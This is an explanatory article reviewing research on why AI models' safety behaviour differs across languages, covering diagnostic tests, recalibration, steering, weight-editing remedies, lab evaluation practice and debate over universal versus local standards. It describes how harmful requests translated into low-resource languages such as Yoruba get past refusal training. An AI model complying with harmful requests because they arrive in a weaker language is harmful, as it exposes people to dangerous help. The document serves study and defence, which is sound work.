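English-only training shifted political opinions about equally in five Western European languages, yet models that refuse harmful requests in English often comply in Yoruba or Tajik. Aligning once closes some gaps between languages and leaves others open. A developer who finds a gap has to work out its cause before choosing a remedy, and the evidence points to four main causes:

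| Cause of the gap | Test that detects it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model barely understands the language | It fails harmless tasks, and even a probe fitted in that language works badly | More text and training in the language |
| The direction is shared but the offset differs | An English probe ranks pairs correctly, but its cut-off fails | Recalibration with a few local examples |
| The written reasoning changes the verdict | The verdict changes when only the reasoning language does | A fixed reasoning language |
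| People in different places properly want different answers | The gap follows the user's country, and people there endorse it | Local preference data |

Several causes can act at once, and sometimes the test itself is flawed. Zhang and colleagues had 945 translations from a widely used set of harmful requests rated by native speakers, who judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", which no model should refuse. Native speakers also examined 30 perfectly translated requests on which models behaved very differently than in English, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI.

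### When the model barely understands the language

A developer can start by testing comprehension with harmless reading questions in the language, because a model that can't follow a question will do badly on the other tests too. If the model passes, the developer can then fit a probe to separate harmful requests in that language from harmless ones that sound dangerous. If even this probe can't tell them apart, there is probably no usable signal to recalibrate.

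Poor comprehension is becoming a less likely explanation for gaps between languages in leading models. Anthropic's developer page *Multilingual support* lists capability scores for four Claude models, which range from 87.0% to 98.5% in Yoruba and from 97.4% to 99.5% in Japanese. But a model that understands a language isn't necessarily safe in it. If refusal training doesn't keep up, a model that gets better at Yoruba will also give more useful answers to harmful requests in Yoruba.

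Researchers disagree about how much safety training has to be in the target language itself. *Who Bridges Safety?* compared safety training on well-resourced languages alone with training that also included less-resourced ones. In both models tested, training on well-resourced languages alone consistently gave worse results in the less-resourced ones. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its training data covered only four of the ten languages it tested, yet the models also became safer in low-resource languages outside the training set. These results are compatible, since safety training can make a model safer in a new language and still work better with examples from that language.

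*LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, argues for training in each language. It measures the share of requests a model refuses in English but not in translation, and attributes the loss of refusals to how preference training is distributed across languages. If that is right, filtering out particular requests will not fix the underlying weakness.

Developers can also combine one model's safety training with another's language training. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) took models trained on low-resource languages and replaced or blended some of their parts with those of a model trained for safety in English. The combined models gave less harmful answers without further training and performed about as well as before on general tests. This only works if someone has already trained a model on the language.

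### When the cut-off is in the wrong place

An offset takes much less work to repair. Aziz and colleagues recommend testing whether a model represents harm in a language before deciding what to fix. They found that one or two examples of each kind often improved the cut-off.

A simple calculation shows why so few can be enough. Take the earlier example of English refusals, where harmful and harmless requests average 2 and 0 with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5. A developer takes $n$ examples of each and puts the cut-off halfway between the two averages. The typical error of the cut-off is

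$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2n}}.$$

With one example of each, the typical error in the cut-off is about 0.35. If the cut-off is too high by this amount, the model refuses 90% of harmful requests instead of 98%. With 32 examples of each, the typical error is 0.06, and the model refuses 97% if the cut-off is too high by that amount. Finding a new direction would require estimating thousands of numbers from the same few examples. Aziz and colleagues found that directions estimated from small local samples usually worked worse than the shared direction with a local cut-off.

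The table shows how well their steering classifier worked, measured by the average gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in the six low-resource languages, in percentage points:

| Model | No intervention | Classifier trained on high-resource languages only | With 32 local examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
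| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Gemma and Qwen made most of their gains without any examples from the target language. The same approach made Llama's results worse until the researchers added examples from that language. Examples from one low-resource language also helped with others, though not equally in every model. Gemma's classifier had an F1 score of 0.91 whether the examples came from the test language or another low-resource one, while Llama's fell from 0.80 to 0.63 when they came from another language. So even models of similar size may differ in whether they need calibrating once or separately for each language.

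Setting a refusal threshold also means choosing which mistakes to accept. A stricter threshold catches more harmful requests but refuses more harmless ones. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) calibrates refusal thresholds on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts. Each model has its own scale of scores, so developers can't copy a threshold from one model to another.

Recalibrating the harm score won't help if later layers don't use it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a model in English and several Indian languages. At layer 11, the harm directions in English and the Indian languages had a cosine of 0.90. The Indian-language directions were 22 to 25 units long, compared with 37.4 for English, so they recovered only about 53% to 60% of the English direction when length was taken into account. But the change in the hidden state that accompanied refusal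 was almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. When the experimenters added the harm direction at layer 10, its effect on refusal faded before the output. In such a model, a developer has to train the step from recognising harm to refusing.

*Minionese* (2026) proposes telling these failures apart by measuring the harm and refusal signals at each layer in each language. A weak harm signal means the model fails to detect the harm. A strong harm signal with a weak refusal signal means the model detects the harm but doesn't act on it. Some languages may show both problems.

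### When the written reasoning changes the verdict

A developer can test for this by changing only the reasoning language, as in the paternity test experiment, and checking that the model follows the instruction. The prompt shouldn't tell the model to imagine being a native speaker.

Using one reasoning language for everyone would remove only the inconsistency that comes from the reasoning language. In that experiment, changing only the story's language reversed about 18% of verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas, and a fixed reasoning language would not prevent those reversals.

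Some systems go further and translate the question itself into English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, describes work in which translating a text before classifying it beat multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. However, *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) argues that translation can change or lose the intent that makes a request dangerous. The car that someone wanted to "warm" shows how easily this happens. A model that reasons in English with the original question still in view should lose less, but it may apply English norms to a family dispute in Korea. A fixed reasoning language therefore suits shared safety rules better than personal advice.

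### When the answers should differ

Stating the user's country in the prompt separates the effect of place from that of language, but it shows only what the model responds to. Only people in that country can help judge whether it responds properly. Researchers should therefore ask native speakers, including those who disagree with the local majority, which answer they prefer.

Aligning languages can damage this kind of adaptation. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) measured the damage for facts. In its example, a user asks for the emergency number without naming a country. If alignment makes the model answer "911" in every language, the model has become more consistent but less useful.

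They measured shared knowledge with a multilingual version of the MMLU exam, in which the right answers are the same everywhere. For local knowledge, they used BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday culture, and removed phrases such as "in Greece" so that the model had to infer the place from the language. They plotted each method by its change in accuracy on the two tests, with transfer on the vertical axis and localization on the horizontal axis. A method that moves up and to the left has gained shared knowledge and lost local knowledge.

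The researchers tested four methods on the base version of Gemma 3 12B in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic:

| Method | How it brings languages together | Shared knowledge (points) | Local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer alignment | trains translations to have similar hidden states | +2.3 | loss |
| Cross-lingual optimization | trains the model to prefer answers in the language of the question, using parallel English data | +1.9 | largest loss, −3.4 points |
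| Multilingual instruction tuning | trains on translated English questions and answers | +0.9 | smallest loss |
| English steering | adds a vector pointing towards English while the model runs | +0.3 | loss |

Middle-layer alignment is the most direct. For a text with hidden state $h$ and its translation with hidden state $h'$, it minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(h,\,h')}}{\sum_b e^{\cos(h,\,h_b)}},$$

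where the sum runs over the texts in the same training batch. The loss falls when translations become more similar than unrelated texts.

All four methods lowered average accuracy on the cultural questions. Three of them involve training on conversations translated from English, and that data could be the cause. But the fourth, English steering, lowered accuracy without such training, so bringing the hidden states closer to English is probably part of the cause.

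To recover local answers, Han and colleagues used the kind of vector that Veselovsky and colleagues had built from prompts with and without a stated country. In the instruction-tuned model, adding this vector at a middle layer raised accuracy on the cultural questions from 46.9% to 48.1% and lowered it slightly on the shared ones. The English vector worked best at layer 20 of 48 and the local vector at layer 28, where the two were also closest to perpendicular. The proposed remedy, Surgical Steering, therefore uses both:

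$$\tilde h^{(20)} = h^{(20)} + \gamma\, v_{\text{EN}}, \qquad \tilde h^{(28)} = h^{(28)} + \gamma\, v_{\text{local}}.$$

The combination gave more shared knowledge than English steering alone and also improved the local answers. It made the models up to 4 percentage points less likely to choose an American or British answer to a question in another language. Steering recovered less when a method had aligned the languages more strongly, and Han and colleagues conclude that some cultural nuance is permanently lost.

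That conclusion goes further than the test allows. The model may still know the Greek emergency number but no longer treat Greek as a sign that the user is in Greece. Adding "in Greece" to the questions would help check this. If accuracy returned to its old level, the model would still have the knowledge. The benchmarks also cover facts rather than values, so the size of the trade-off for values remains unknown. The risk is probably greatest for methods that make entire hidden states similar across languages, because they can weaken the language cue that a model uses to adapt advice about ageing parents.

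### Methods that work language by language

A narrower change might repair safety in one language and leave the rest of the model alone. In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that matter most in each language. They gave a model simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, with the example answers shuffled. Then they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from prompts with correct examples, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. They selected the heads that helped most for editing.

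Next, they trained a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtracted the original weights from the copy's. The difference, $H$, is a rough description of what makes the model harmful. They kept only the part of $H$ that belongs to the selected heads, $\hat H$, and subtracted it from the original model:

$$M_{\text{safe}} = M - \lambda \hat H.$$

This changes about 3% of an 8-billion-parameter model. General exam scores hardly changed. The researchers use the same description of harm for every language and vary only where they remove it.

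They also made a universal version that edits only heads important in at least 75% of the languages. Averaging their published results for four models gives these rates of harmful answers, in percent, on MultiJail, a benchmark of harmful requests that they extended to 12 languages:

| Languages | Before | After the universal edit | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five high-resource | 28.6 | 12.7 | 56% |
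| Four medium-resource | 29.6 | 19.3 | 35% |
| Three low-resource | 25.6 | 17.4 | 32% |

Banerjee and colleagues report that the version with separate attention heads for each language reduced harmful answers by about 40–60% in high-resource languages and 15–30% in low-resource ones. Choosing heads separately seems to add little over the universal version, and neither version helps the weakest languages most. The figures are uncertain because the researchers write that starting rates in low-resource languages were often above 60%, but the highest rate in their table is 52%. The universal version also made some results worse. On the team's own benchmark, the rate of harmful answers from Phi 3.5 in Thai rose from 5% to 16%.

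Before the edit, Mistral gave harmful answers to 5% of the requests in Telugu, compared with 35% in English. It may have understood too little Telugu to help anyone do harm, which is another reason to test comprehension first.

*MPO* (2025) instead trains the whole model so that its other languages match its strongest one. The reward gap is how much a model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one, and *MPO* brings this gap in each language closer to the gap in the dominant language, such as English. If an offset has shrunk the gap in Swahili, this should widen it again. The method did better than competing methods on three model families, but it needs a dominant language worth copying. Grok gave more unsafe answers in English than in Bengali, so matching English would risk making its Bengali answers less safe.

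### What laboratories test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely happens in languages other than English, and then only in a few well-resourced ones. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages.

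The brief recommends separate results for each language instead of one overall score. An attacker can choose the language, so the weakest one matters more than the average. In Wang and colleagues' refusal results, Llama 3.1 8B complied with an average of 13.8% of harmful requests across 14 languages, but with 82.9% in Yoruba. Since nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth, the Frontier Model Forum suggests full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for others and a minimum level of safety for the rest. It recommends wider coverage for attacks designed to break safeguards.

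Developers also need to test the model and the finished product separately. A product may include a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, so a failure in Telugu could come from the model or the classifier. A test of general knowledge won't reveal such a failure. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, a report on models that classify content under a written policy, gives exam results in 14 languages but acknowledges that they don't directly measure classification.

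The automated graders need checking as well. In a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and compared automated judgments with those of human experts. The two differed most in Japanese and Telugu. Some outside evaluations now cover more languages. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) includes 18.

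Anthropic reports that evaluations in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models, had already shown differences between languages in what Claude knows and how it handles sensitive requests. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* analysed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. After controlling for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, it found that Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Someone who asks about a business plan in Hindi could therefore get a different impression of its quality from someone who asks about the same plan in Russian.

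Anthropic doesn't know how much of this variation is desirable, and Claude's constitution, which sets out the model's intended values, doesn't specify how those values should vary by language. The measurement is also limited. The Decoder points out that the four axes behind the analysis capture only about 15% of the remaining variation, and that a Claude model assigned the labels.

### One standard or several?

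Supporters of a single standard argue that a Yoruba speaker should be as safe from a model's harmful advice as an English speaker, and that auditors can check one set of rules more easily than dozens. *MPO* argues that safety guidelines are universal principles, so transferring them from the dominant language is reasonable.

The people who write the standard may mistake their own norms for universal ones. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, asked Claude Sonnet 55 questions from the World Values Survey, both directly and as requests for advice. On most of them, Claude's position lay outside the range of every country surveyed, and a standard that matches no population is hard to defend as universal. Adding cultural context changed the tone of Claude's advice but barely changed its substance. This last result may depend on the questions, since Jeripity Venkata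 found that naming a country did shift Claude's advice.

People who favour local adaptation want to avoid this export of norms. Translated tests also miss harms that have no English equivalent. Singapore's media regulator organised an exercise in which more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries elicited over 1,000 stereotypes from models in regional languages. Governments have their own reasons to want adaptation, and OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that follows the local curriculum.

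People who speak the same language can hold different values. Arabic speakers, for example, live in many countries and disagree within each of them. Adapting a model to local values can therefore leave the people who most need independent advice with the least protection. Preference data from a majority could make the model side with a family against a daughter who doesn't want an arranged marriage, even when she is the one asking. A government could also present its own preferences as the culture's.

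One approach tries to avoid both problems by sharing safety limits and letting contested values vary. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) aimed to align models with global and local preferences together. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) takes a version of this position. Some limits, such as those on helping with terrorism or mass surveillance, apply everywhere. In ChatGPT, localization may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires an omission, the answer must state what kind of information is missing and why.

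This leaves the hardest decision open, because people disagree about which questions are cultural and which concern safety. One person may see advice on divorce or abortion as a cultural matter, while another sees it as a safety matter. The law can also change how a question must be treated. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rules for model behaviour, prohibits localization from overriding any principle above the level of a "guideline", except to comply with the law. Telling users that something is missing still leaves them without it.

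Developers may need local knowledge to apply even an agreed limit. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an answer about biological materials may pose little risk in a country that controls access to them and real danger in one that doesn't. A developer who wants the same level of protection in both countries may need its model to answer differently in each.
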